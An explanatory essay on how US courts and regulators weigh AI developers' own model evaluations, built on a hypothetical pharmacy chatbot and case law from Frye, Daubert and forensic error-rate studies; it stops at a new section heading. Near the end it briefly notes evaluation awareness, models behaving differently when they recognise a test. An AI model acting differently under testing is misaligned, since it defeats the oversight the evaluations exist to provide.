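# When Courts and Regulators Should Trust AI Developers' Evaluations of Their Own Models

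## Developer-run evaluations and the legal rules for weighing them

A developer-run evaluation is a test of an AI model that the model's developer designed, ran or paid for. It might measure how often the model answers medical questions correctly, how often it repeats passages from books in its training data, or whether it would help someone break into a computer network. Developers publish many of the results, and engineers use them to decide what to fix. Developers now also submit them to judges, to consumer-protection agencies that doubt an advertised accuracy figure, and to the authorities that supervise the most capable models in California and the European Union.

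A developer knows its model better than anyone else does, and often only the developer has the access needed to run a given test. The developer also stands to lose money if the test goes badly. American courts have dealt with evidence from parties with a stake in the outcome before, in disputes over drugs, tires and railway accidents, and a judge today would turn to the rules from those cases.

### The parts of an evaluation

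A hypothetical company, Alder, has an assistant called Alder 2 that answers customers' questions on pharmacy websites. In July, a customer who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether she can take ibuprofen for back pain. Alder 2 tells her she can. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital and sues. In its defense, Alder cites one sentence from its own safety report: Alder 2 gave unsafe answers to 2 of 500 medication questions (0.4%).

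Alder controlled everything that went into that number.

| Part of the evaluation | What Alder chose | What Alder could have chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The March release, tested on Alder's own computers | The version on the pharmacy's site in July, with the pharmacy's added instructions |
| Task set | 500 questions by Alder's staff, 40 of them about combining drugs | Real customers' questions, or combinations only |
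| Elicitation | One tidy question per conversation, one attempt, a drug database switched on | Long, muddled conversations, repeated attempts, no database |
| Scoring rule | "Unsafe" means recommending something dangerous; another AI model does the grading | Missing warnings count as well; pharmacists do the grading |
| Reported figure | A single average over all 500 questions | A separate rate for combinations, a margin of error, the results of earlier runs |

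The model version matters because the same name can refer to different things. A base model is a model before the further training that turns it into an assistant. The production system is what users interact with, including that later training and any filters or other safeguards the company has added. Alder tested an assistant, but four months later the customer used a production system that the pharmacy had altered.

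Elicitation means the prompts, tools, settings and number of attempts that a tester uses to bring out a behavior. A tester who asks once will find less than one who asks ten times in different ways. How much of that effort is appropriate depends on the dispute. A tester might sensibly make ten hostile attempts to learn whether a determined user could get dangerous instructions, but not to learn what happens to ordinary pharmacy customers.

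The average can hide a much higher failure rate on one kind of question. Suppose that both unsafe answers came from the 40 questions about combining drugs, the kind that the injured customer asked. The failure rate for those questions is then 2 in 40, or 5%, more than twelve times the published 0.4%. Because 40 questions is a very small sample, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is wide, from about 0.6% to 17%. Even the published figure has an interval of roughly 0.05% to 1.4%, which accounts only for sampling variation and depends on the questions resembling what customers ask and the grader being right every time.

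If the grading model catches only half of the unsafe answers, Alder 2 probably gave about four of them. A grader can also mark a harmless answer unsafe. The false-positive rate is how often a test makes this kind of error, reporting something that is not there. But missed unsafe answers matter more when a company wants to prove safety. Alder's evidence consists mostly of 498 negative results, meaning failures to find the behavior that the test looked for. A negative result is weak evidence until someone shows that the test would have caught the behavior had it been present.

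Someone has to pick the questions, and a cautious company could have chosen the same design, so none of this makes Alder dishonest. But a judge who sees only the report's final sentence can't tell whether Alder designed the evaluation carefully or to produce a convenient result.

### From Frye to Daubert

For most of the twentieth century, American judges left that problem to the experts' own profession. In *Frye v. United States* (1923), a murder defendant wanted to use a lie-detection test based on blood pressure and offered testimony from William Marston, the psychologist who had devised it. The federal appeals court in Washington excluded the test because it had not yet gained general acceptance in its field.

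The Supreme Court dropped the general acceptance rule for federal courts seventy years later, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993). The families of two children with serious birth defects blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug that the mothers had taken during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and an unpublished reanalysis of earlier human studies. The lower courts rejected this evidence as not generally accepted. The justices found that Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony, did not require general acceptance, and thought such a rigid standard was "at odds with the Rules' liberal thrust". Instead, before a jury hears an expert, the trial judge must be satisfied that the testimony rests on a reliable foundation and is relevant to the case.

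Lawyers and scientists use the word "reliable" differently. To a scientist, a test is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. A bathroom scale that always reads five pounds heavy is reliable but not valid. The justices wrote that the legal reliability of scientific evidence rests on its scientific validity, so a court that asks whether Alder's evaluation is reliable is mainly asking whether it is valid.

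The other half of the judge's task is to assess fit, which is how well what was tested matches what the court must decide. In the Court's example, a study of the moon's phases could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark, but not whether a man behaved irrationally that night, unless someone had proved a link between the moon's phases and irrational behavior.

The Court offered five considerations for judging reliability but warned that "we do not presume to set out a definitive checklist or test" (quoted in Berger (2011), *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony*). Alder's 0.4% satisfies some of them much better than others.

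Testability is the easiest to meet in theory, since anyone could put 500 questions to Alder 2 and count the bad answers. In practice, an opponent needs the questions, the grading model with its instructions, and the March version of Alder 2 to repeat the test. If Alder has retired that version or treats the questions as a trade secret, nobody outside the company can test its claim.

Peer review helps Alder less than it may expect, because no reviewer examined this run, even though a journal might well have published the general method of grading one model with another. The Court treated publication as relevant but not decisive, since good new work may not have been published yet.

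The error rate that matters under *Daubert* is that of the method, which here means how often the grader mislabels an answer. Alder's 0.4% is the failure rate of the model, and confusing the two would help Alder. Alder could measure the grader's error rate cheaply by having pharmacists regrade a random sample of answers without seeing the first grade. If it never did so, its method has no known error rate, a problem critics also found in long-accepted forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison.

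The next consideration is the standards that control how a technique operates. Before testing begins, a written protocol would define "unsafe" and specify how many runs the company will do and which ones it will report. If Alder's staff chose their narrow definition of "unsafe" after seeing a first batch of answers, the number partly reflects that choice.

General acceptance is still one of the five factors, and it is probably Alder's strongest. AI developers routinely use question sets with automated grading. However, they accept them mostly for comparing versions of a model, which is different from accepting them as estimates of how many pharmacy customers will be harmed.

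Several states, including New York, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, still follow versions of *Frye*. In those states, Alder could argue that using a common method is enough, and the judge might never consider the missing error rate. A federal court in Manhattan could therefore exclude an evaluation that a nearby state court might admit.

### Joiner, Kumho Tire and the 2023 amendment

Berger noted that the *Daubert* opinion left procedural matters open, including how closely an appeals court should review the trial judge's decision. The Supreme Court answered that question in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997). Robert Joiner, an electrician, blamed his lung cancer on exposure to PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice injected with massive doses. The Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical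 gap" between the data and the opinion, and that a court need not accept a connection supported only by the expert's say-so.

*Joiner* is the most dangerous case for Alder. Even if Alder's count of 2 in 500 is accurate, its witness must still show how that result supports the claim that Alder 2 was safe for this pharmacy's customers in July, when the version, set-up and mix of questions all differed from those in the evaluation. The witness needs separate evidence to account for each difference. *Joiner* also limits appeals courts to overturning rulings on whether to admit expert evidence only for abuse of discretion, so two trial judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same evaluation and both rulings could stand.

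*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) concerned a fatal minivan accident that followed a tire blowout. The family's expert had examined the tire by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. The Court extended the judge's duty to screen expert testimony from scientific testimony to all expert testimony, but left the judge free to choose which *Daubert* factors suit the subject. Alder therefore cannot avoid screening by calling its evaluation engineering rather than science. The Court also required an expert to show in court the "same level of intellectual rigor" as practitioners in the field, so the plaintiff can check Alder's files for the standard its own engineers use. If they insist on 5,000 questions and human graders before they will approve a release, a 500-question test with an automated grader falls short of that standard.

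The text of Rule 702 now incorporates these decisions. Since December 2023, the side offering an expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The burden was not new, but many courts had treated these requirements as questions of weight and left them to the jury, as Judge Jesse Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, a report from the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. The judiciary has since approved for public comment a change that would write the more-likely-than-not standard into Rule 104(a), which governs preliminary questions of admissibility generally (Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, 2026).

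A developer that keeps its test questions secret makes its burden of proof harder to meet. Alder has to show that its data and methods were good enough, and it will struggle to do that while withholding the questions. The plaintiff does not have to show that the questions were unrepresentative.

Judges can consult the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* for help with the science. The Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research and education agency, produces it with the National Academies. Berger's chapter is from the third edition, and the fourth, from 2025, adds a chapter on artificial intelligence. The manual is not binding, and its contents have become contentious. The judiciary removed the new edition's chapter on climate science, and the National Academy of Sciences will review how the chapter came about, according to Law360's *Nat'l Science Org To Review Judiciary's Nixed Climate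 Chapter*.

### Tests and records that a company makes for a lawsuit

The Bendectin case went back to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court in California, which had to apply the new standard. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1995), Judge Alex Kozinski gave great weight to a consideration outside the five factors: whether the experts' opinions grew out of research they had done independently of the litigation or were developed for testimony. He reasoned that earlier research has already faced ordinary scientific scrutiny, and that nobody was paying for a particular answer. Experts without such research can still qualify if they point to peer-reviewed publication, or if they explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and cite an objective source showing that at least a recognized minority of scientists in their field use the same method. The families' experts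 did neither, and the court ruled for the drug company. Kozinski made an allowance for fields like fingerprint identification, which are used mainly in court.

When a company tests its own model, the date of the test is a weak sign of independence. Alder's March evaluation came before the injury and the lawsuit, which is the timing Kozinski favored. But he trusted earlier research because the researcher had no stake in the result, and Alder already had a stake in March because it had a product to sell. The alternative he allowed, a full account of the method checked against an outside source, therefore deserves more attention. The plaintiff also has a stake in the result. If her expert sent thousands of prompts to Alder 2 after she filed suit and reports the ten worst answers, that research was done for litigation, and the judge should want to see the rest of the answers.

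The Supreme Court addressed a related difficulty with company records in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943). Two days after a train hit a car at a crossing and killed the driver's wife, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railroad official and a state representative. He died before the trial, and the railroad offered his statement as a business record. Courts admit such records even though their makers are not there to answer questions, because businesses depend on the records and have reason to get them right. The Court refused to admit the engineer's statement because, although the railroad routinely took accident statements, their "primary utility is in litigating, not in railroading".

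The modern business-records exception, Rule 803(6), covers records that a business makes and keeps as part of its regular activity, unless the opponent shows that the source or circumstances make them untrustworthy. An evaluation that Alder runs before every release, and uses to decide whether to ship, can reasonably be considered part of that activity. A retest that its lawyers ordered in August looks much more like the engineer's statement. The published safety report falls between the two, since Alder wrote it largely to reassure customers and regulators. Even if a record satisfies Rule 803(6), Alder must still satisfy Rule 702 when it asks a jury to draw an expert conclusion from the results.

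### Why a bad result comes in more easily than a good one

Suppose that in April an Alder engineer wrote to a colleague, "Combinations are failing at 5%. We should hold the launch." The plaintiff can probably put that message before the jury easily, but Alder must argue to have its own 0.4% figure admitted.

The difference comes from the law of hearsay, which generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove that what they assert is true. The usual objection to such statements is that nobody can cross-examine the person who made them. That objection carries little weight when the statement is Alder's own. Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, including statements by its employees about matters within their jobs. The exemption does not require proof that the statement was trustworthy or that the engineer had firsthand knowledge. The message must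 still be relevant, and the judge can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

The exemption does not apply when Alder offers its own report. The report is then hearsay, and Alder needs an exception such as the one for business records. Alder could also call an expert who relies on the report. Rule 703 lets experts rely on hearsay of a kind that others in their field would reasonably use, but Furman notes that it strictly limits how much of that hearsay they may disclose to the jury. Either way, the conclusion Alder draws must satisfy Rule 702.

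The imbalance is defensible because companies seldom invent damaging facts about themselves. Its drawback is that a developer that looks hard for failures and records them creates evidence against itself, while one that barely looks creates none. A court can partly offset this by giving little credit to a clean result from a developer that hardly searched. It should also be slow to treat a long list of known failures as proof that the model is worse than its rivals. Even if an engineer's 5% figure is easily admitted into evidence, it may come from a rough test with its own errors.

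### Admissibility, weight and regulators

Everything so far concerns admissibility, the judge's decision whether the jury may hear the evidence. Weight is how much admitted evidence should count, which the jury decides, or the judge in a trial without a jury. Alder's number could be admitted under Rule 702, and the jury could still give it no weight after the plaintiff's lawyer has asked about the 40 questions. This distinction is less sharp early in a case, when judges deciding whether to grant a temporary order often consider material that they might exclude at trial.

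Regulators mostly decide only how much weight to give evidence, not whether to admit it. *Daubert* interprets a rule for federal courts and does not bind agencies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency holding a formal hearing may receive any oral or documentary evidence and need exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. Its decision must still rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert at a disability benefits hearing testified to the number of jobs still open to a former carpenter but declined to hand over the private surveys behind some of her figures. The Supreme Court held that her testimony could still count as substantial evidence, though such a refusal might make an expert less believable in a particular case. An expert who withheld the data in a federal trial would have much more difficulty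 getting the testimony admitted under Rule 702.

So Alder might submit its 0.4% figure to an agency without showing the test questions or having the grader checked. The agency can often demand both, and under consumer-protection law advertisers are separately expected to have proof of their claims before they make them. But unless a statute sets a standard, the agency's staff decide how closely to examine the figure. The *Daubert* questions are useful there too, because they are good questions about any measurement, even when no rule requires anyone to ask them.

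### Proposed Rule 707

Since 2025, much of the legal discussion of AI evidence in the United States has been about a draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The draft rule covers machine output that a party offers as evidence, not tests of the machine. If a hospital asked Alder 2 what had caused the customer's bleeding and offered the answer to the jury with no expert to vouch for it, Rule 707 would apply. When Alder's head of testing testifies about the 0.4% figure, ordinary Rule 702 applies, whether or not Rule 707 is adopted.

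The drafters wanted to close a gap in Rule 702, which covers an expert who uses AI to reach an opinion but does not clearly cover AI output offered alone, or through a witness who, in Furman's example of facial recognition, merely "pressed the button". If the same content would have had to meet Rule 702's four requirements coming from a human witness, the version published for comment in August 2025 would have admitted "machine-generated evidence" without an expert only if it met them too. It exempted simple scientific instruments; the law firm Proskauer gives thermometers and scales as examples.

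The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that it held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Many commenters objected to the breadth of "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the phrase, read literally, covers a computer printout. Proskauer reports that the American Association for Justice worried about location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Others feared that the cost of technical experts would favor rich litigants. The Justice Department, whose representative had cast the only vote against publication, wrote that the rule "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*). LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association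 called the rule redundant.

The rule also had supporters. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* records the College's endorsement, on the ground that such output often serves the same function as expert testimony. If the first two groups are right about criminal cases, the argument that the problem is speculative is much weaker.

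In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft. The new text replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", requires reasonable notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof. The draft note gives the example of "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error".

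A party could use a developer-run evaluation by that route, as the foundation for admitting a model's output. Under the draft note, judges would consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it, and whether such evaluators and the opposing party can get access to it, for instance through research licenses that are available in practice. Alder's evaluation would do badly on all three points. The note is only a draft, but it comes closer than anything in the existing rules to listing what a court should ask about a developer's test.

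The committee did not send the new version out for comment. In June the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters, returned it for further study, and its September report listed the rule as still under consideration. The drafters scheduled a symposium with technical experts and lawyers for October 15, 2026, to examine whether the rule was needed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* urged them to also consider whether a jury can properly test AI evidence when there is no expert to cross-examine. The symposium could not produce a binding rule, because the revised text would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*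 describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

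## Fingerprint and firearms examination and the demand for measured error rates

American courts accepted fingerprint and firearms comparisons for decades before anyone properly measured how often examiners got them wrong. In 1984 the Justice Department called fingerprinting "infallible". A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit later testified to an error rate of one in 11 million cases. The FBI had made 11 million identifications over 11 years and he knew of one mistake, so his figure assumed that every mistake had come to light. An AI developer makes the same assumption if it calculates its model's error rate by dividing complaints received by the number of conversations.

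By 2016, DNA testing had cleared 342 convicted defendants. Many of their convictions had rested partly on faulty testimony about hair, bullets or bitemarks. Congress ordered a review, which the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published in 2009 as *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. The report concluded that prosecutors were introducing much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation". Firearms examiners, for instance, could not say how many points of similarity they needed for a given level of confidence.

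Seven years later the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists and engineers, assessed the methods one at a time in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016). It accepted fingerprint examination as valid but with a substantial error rate. It found that firearms examination had not been shown to be valid, because only one suitable study existed. It considered bitemark analysis so poor that it advised against spending much money on improving the method.

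### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST divided validity into two parts. A method has foundational validity if suitable studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that are good enough for its intended use. "Repeatable" means that the same examiner gets the same result from the same samples, and "reproducible" means that different examiners do. Validity as applied means that a particular examiner can use the method reliably and did so in the case at hand. The two parts correspond to Rule 702's requirements that methods be reliable and that they be reliably applied.

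In PCAST's view, experience can't establish foundational validity because casework seldom reveals the right answer. An examiner can compare prints for thirty years without learning which matches were wrong. Professional certificates, training manuals and agreement among colleagues can't establish validity either.

To establish foundational validity for its figure of 2 unsafe answers in 500, Alder would have to prove that written questions and an automated grader can measure how often a model gives dangerous advice. For validity as applied, it would have to prove that its staff ran the March test properly and that the result holds for the system the customer used in July.

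### How a black-box study works

Fingerprint examiners compare a smudged or partial print from a crime scene with a clean print from a known person. Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that guns leave on bullets and cartridge cases. Both use personal judgment, not a fixed formula, to decide what counts as a match, so PCAST wanted researchers to treat the examiner as a black box and study only the answers.

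In a black-box study, researchers prepare pairs of samples whose true source they know, and hide that information from the examiners. Each examiner calls each pair an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. The false-positive rate is the share of different-source pairs that examiners call identifications. PCAST also wanted the samples to be as difficult as those in real cases, the analysis plan to be fixed in advance, and the data to be open to other scientists. It wanted separate groups to repeat the work, and people with no stake in the outcome to run or oversee it.

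The FBI and its collaborators published the first large fingerprint study of this kind in 2011. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs each, from a pool of 520 same-source and 224 different-source pairs. They made the different-source pairs hard by searching 58 million prints for close lookalikes. The examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 conclusive decisions on different-source pairs, a rate of 0.17%.

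PCAST thought jurors should also hear the upper 95% confidence bound, the highest true error rate reasonably compatible with the result. For the FBI study, that bound was 0.33%, or 1 in 306. The table gives PCAST's figures for the main studies, excluding inconclusive answers.

| Study | False positives / conclusive answers | Estimated rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints, 2011 | 6 / 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
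| Miami-Dade police, fingerprints, 2014 | 42 / 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Four closed-set firearms studies | 2 / 10,207 | 0.02% | 0.06% (1 in 1,612) |
| Miami-Dade police, firearms, 2013 | 4 / 192 | 2.1% | 4.7% (1 in 21) |
| Ames Laboratory, firearms, 2014 | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

The Miami-Dade fingerprint error rate was about 25 times the FBI's and far above the FBI study's upper confidence bound, even though the Miami-Dade researchers had not sought out lookalike prints. A confidence bound accounts for chance in sampling but not for differences in participants, materials or procedure, which is a good reason to want a second study by different researchers.

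PCAST relied on the FBI's study even though the FBI had an obvious stake in it and, as PCAST pointed out, no disinterested party had taken part. The researchers had chosen hard cases, hidden the answers and published in a leading journal. The FBI also made the data freely available, and *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) reanalyzed it. A developer could do all of this when testing its own model. It is harder to overlook who did the testing when most of the validation came from the developer, as with the DNA software TrueAllele.

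### Why the early firearms studies looked so good

In the four closed-set studies, examiners matched questioned bullets or cartridge cases to a set of known guns, and the right gun was always in the set. An examiner could get a perfect score by always picking the closest match. In a real case the right gun may be missing, and then the closest match is wrong. The director of the Defense Forensic Science Center compared studies of this general type to a Sudoku puzzle, in which early answers help to fill in later ones. Multiple-choice tests of AI models have a similar weakness, because they list the safe answer among the options and a customer's question doesn't.

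The director's agency helped pay for a better study by the Ames Laboratory, a national laboratory with no connection to law enforcement. Its researchers fired 25 new Ruger pistols and sent 218 examiners 15 separate problems each. Each problem had one questioned cartridge case and three known to come from a single gun. In ten of the 15 problems, a different gun had fired the questioned case, but the researchers did not tell the examiners how many.

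Five examiners made 20 of the 22 false identifications. The 1.5% average is therefore higher than most examiners' error rates and far too low for a few, and a juror can't tell from it which kind of examiner is testifying. PCAST wanted regular proficiency tests to show this, but the president of the leading testing company had said publicly that "easy tests are favored by the community".

In a second Ames study, 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports false-positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. Errors again clustered, with 13 examiners making 54 of the 112 definite errors, according to *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1* (2021).

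### Inconclusive answers

In the first Ames study, examiners looked at 2,178 different-source pairs. They correctly eliminated 1,421, wrongly matched 22 and called 735 inconclusive. The error rate depends almost entirely on how one counts the inconclusive results.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as correct | 22 / 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 / 1,443 | 1.5% |
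| Counted as wrong | 757 / 2,178 | 34.8% |

Researchers almost always count inconclusive answers as correct, according to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022). The Ames researchers defended this by arguing that some samples carry too few useful marks, and that an honest examiner should then decline to decide. Declining is sensible in a laboratory, but scoring it as correct would give a perfect score to someone who answered "inconclusive" every time. The examiners also knew that they were in a study and that the answer would not count against them. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* acknowledges that researchers have limited information about where examiners set their thresholds in casework, so it is uncertain how readily examiners answer "inconclusive" in real cases.

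PCAST preferred to leave inconclusive answers out of the error rate, because a defendant normally faces a definite match. It gave the example of a method that produces 990 inconclusive answers and 10 false matches in 1,000 tries. If the inconclusive answers count as correct, the error rate is 1%, even though every definite answer was wrong. PCAST has the better argument about what to tell a jury that has just heard of a match. The 34.8% figure measures how often examiners failed to clear a gun that had not fired the cartridge. That can matter to an innocent owner too, but it isn't the rate of false matches. The safest course is to publish the numbers of false matches, inconclusive answers and correct exclusions.

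Refusals create the same problem in a model evaluation. Suppose Alder 2 declined to answer 200 of the 500 medication questions and told the customer to ask a pharmacist. Its unsafe rate is 0.4% if Alder counts refusals as safe and 0.67% if it leaves them out. If refusals count as failures, the rate is 40.4%. The injured customer got a definite answer, so the 0.67% rate fits her case best of the three. A pharmacy deciding whether the assistant is worth paying for would care more about the 40.4%. If the test is meant to show whether a model *could* help someone break into a network, a refusal proves little, because the same model may comply when the user rewords the request.

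Discarded runs are more troublesome, because a reader may never learn of them. In the Miami-Dade fingerprint study, 35 of the 42 false identifications looked like clerical slips, though the researchers couldn't be sure. Excluding those 35 cuts the rate of false identifications from 4.2% to 0.7%. PCAST refused to treat the lower figure as the study's error rate, because nobody should remove errors after seeing the results. A developer may have good reasons to discard runs that crashed or timed out, but it should write the rule beforehand and report how many runs it dropped. Otherwise it could discard the long, muddled conversations in which its model does worst.

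### What a clean result can prove

Suppose that Alder runs a new test of 300 questions and finds no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

A model that gives dangerous advice once in every hundred answers would pass the whole test about one time in twenty. If it answers 100,000 such questions a month, it would give 1,000 dangerous answers. Dividing 3 by the number of clean tests gives an approximate upper bound on the error rate. The bound is 3% for 100 clean tests, which is PCAST's own example, and Alder would need about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

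The calculation also assumes that the grader notices every unsafe answer. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Asking one question 300 times, for example, would measure only how the model handles that question. Alder's staff might have written 30 questions and reworded each one ten times. If the model handles all ten versions of each question the same way, Alder has run only 30 tests, and the bound rises to about 9.5%. Usually the versions will agree only partly, and statisticians then estimate the effective number of tests as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the total, *m* is the number of versions per question and *r* is the correlation between their results. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 prompts count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5%.

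The Justice Department wrongly suggested to PCAST that when a second examiner checks the first, their error rates can be multiplied, so that two examiners who each err once in 100 cases would both err only once in 10,000. PCAST replied that both examiners may misjudge the same difficult print. A developer that multiplies its model's failure rate by its safety filter's likewise assumes that prompts that make the model fail are no more likely than others to get past the filter.

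### The replies from prosecutors and examiners

On the day PCAST published its report, the Justice Department said the panel had discredited its work by ignoring numerous published studies that seemed to meet its criteria. The National District Attorneys Association (2016) wrote to President Obama to object to the report's logic. PCAST asked for the missing studies. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) reported that 26 parties had responded and cited more than 400 papers, most of which it had already reviewed. In late December the Justice Department told the panel it had no additional studies to offer.

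Many forensic organizations argued that a method could be valid without this kind of testing. They cited examiners' experience, professional standards and research on how much fingerprints or hairs vary. According to PCAST, none proposed another way to establish how accurate a judgment-based method is. One committee conceded that nobody knew the error rate of microscopic hair comparison but denied that this made the discipline any less scientific. PCAST replied, persuasively, that the missing error rate was the central issue. An FBI study had found that 11% of the hairs its examiners had matched under the microscope came from different people.

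The fingerprint specialists objected more persuasively that a rush to run black-box studies might use up money needed to replace personal judgment with objective measurement. PCAST partly agreed, at least for methods like fingerprint examination that had already passed.

Examiners in the second Ames study commented that they faced obstacles they could normally overcome in their own laboratories, such as being unable to fire the gun again for more samples and not knowing how much time had passed between firings. The researchers also pointed out that no second examiner had checked the conclusions. These conditions could have raised the error rate, but the examiners also knew they were being tested and could answer "inconclusive" without penalty, which could have lowered it. Nobody knows the net effect.

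### Abruquah v. State

In August 2012 someone shot Ivan Aguirre-Herrera five times in the Maryland house he shared with Kobina Abruquah. A police firearms examiner, Scott McVeigh, told the jury without qualification that four bullets and a fragment had come from Abruquah's Taurus revolver. The jury convicted Abruquah.

Maryland's highest court ordered a new trial by 4 votes to 3, as Newsday reported in *Maryland's highest court limits use of ballistics evidence at trials*. In the majority opinion in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*, Chief Justice Matthew Fader (2023) applied the *Daubert* standard, which Maryland had adopted three years earlier. He called the low false-positive rates by far the best evidence for the prosecution, but he doubted that they were reliable.

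Much of Fader's doubt came from the second Ames study, in which examiners called 65.3% of the different-source bullet sets inconclusive. Adding only the inconclusive answers that leaned toward a match to the errors would raise the false-positive rate for bullets from 0.7% to 10.13%. David Faigman, a law dean and an expert for the defense, counted every inconclusive answer as wrong and got an overall error rate of 53%. Fader didn't adopt that figure, but he observed that examiners almost never answered "inconclusive" in closed-set studies and often did in open ones, which suggested that something besides the marks on the bullets was influencing them.

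The study had also tested consistency. When examiners saw the same different-source bullets again, they chose the same category 64.7% of the time. A second examiner agreed with the first only 30.9% of the time. Yet in real casework, where second reviewers knew the first examiner's answer, James Hamby, a prosecution expert with almost 50 years in the field, could not recall one ever disagreeing.

Fader also questioned whether the results applied to the gun in the case, a Taurus revolver. Examiners had correctly matched 89.7% of same-source bullet sets from Beretta pistols but only 56.6% of those from Rugers, and the court had little evidence of how accurate they would be with a Taurus.

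The court held that a firearms examiner may say that the marks on a bullet are consistent or inconsistent with a particular gun, but may not say without qualification that the gun fired it. A judge could treat a developer's test the same way. The judge could let Alder's witness report that an automated grader flagged 2 of 500 answers from the March version, but stop the witness from adding that Alder 2 was safe.

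The examiners' professional body, AFTE, responded that the majority had overlooked the foundations of the discipline, minimized the role of jurors and left "unqualified" testimony vaguely defined. The third complaint has some force, since a juror may take "consistent with" to mean "match". Maryland courts have since applied the distinction. In 2025 an appeals court upheld testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of ballistics evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025). A few courts elsewhere had imposed similar limits before *Abruquah*, but Fader acknowledged that they were in the minority.

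### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nobody can fully inspect how a forensic examiner or an AI model reaches a conclusion, so a court needs to know how often each is wrong on problems with known answers. Both may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. PCAST wanted laboratories to slip test samples into ordinary casework without telling the examiners, much as airport security officials send hidden weapons through their own checkpoints. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a reason to do something similar with AI. A developer could also plant answers it knows are dangerous among those it sends to its grader, to measure how many the grader misses.

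But a model is much easier to test than a firearms examiner. The second Ames study needed 173 examiners for 8,640 comparisons, while Alder could put that many questions to Alder 2 in an afternoon. Alder could also rerun the injured customer's exact question thousands of times, on the July version with the pharmacy's instructions in place, and report how often the model gave the dangerous answer. No study of firearms examiners can reproduce the facts of one case that closely. A developer that offers a court 300 prompts therefore has less excuse for a wide margin of error than a crime laboratory does.

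When tests are easy to repeat, it is also easier to pick a flattering result. If a model's true failure rate is 1%, a single 300-question test has about a 5% chance of finding no failures. If the developer runs 20 such tests with fresh questions, the chance that at least one finds no failures is about 63%. A court that sees only that test will badly overrate the model, so the number of tests run matters as much as the number of questions in each.

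The other large difference is how long a result stays useful. Fingerprint examination changes slowly, and a court can still learn something about today's examiners from a 2011 study. A developer may replace its model within months, before outside researchers can finish and publish a study. The test itself can last longer. If Alder keeps its grader and scoring rules fixed, researchers can spend a year checking how many unsafe answers the grader misses, and Alder can then run the same test on each new version in a day. It would still need fresh questions, in case the old ones were in the new model's training data, and it would have to keep a working copy of every version it might need to defend in court.

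## TrueAllele, the DNA software validated mainly by its developer

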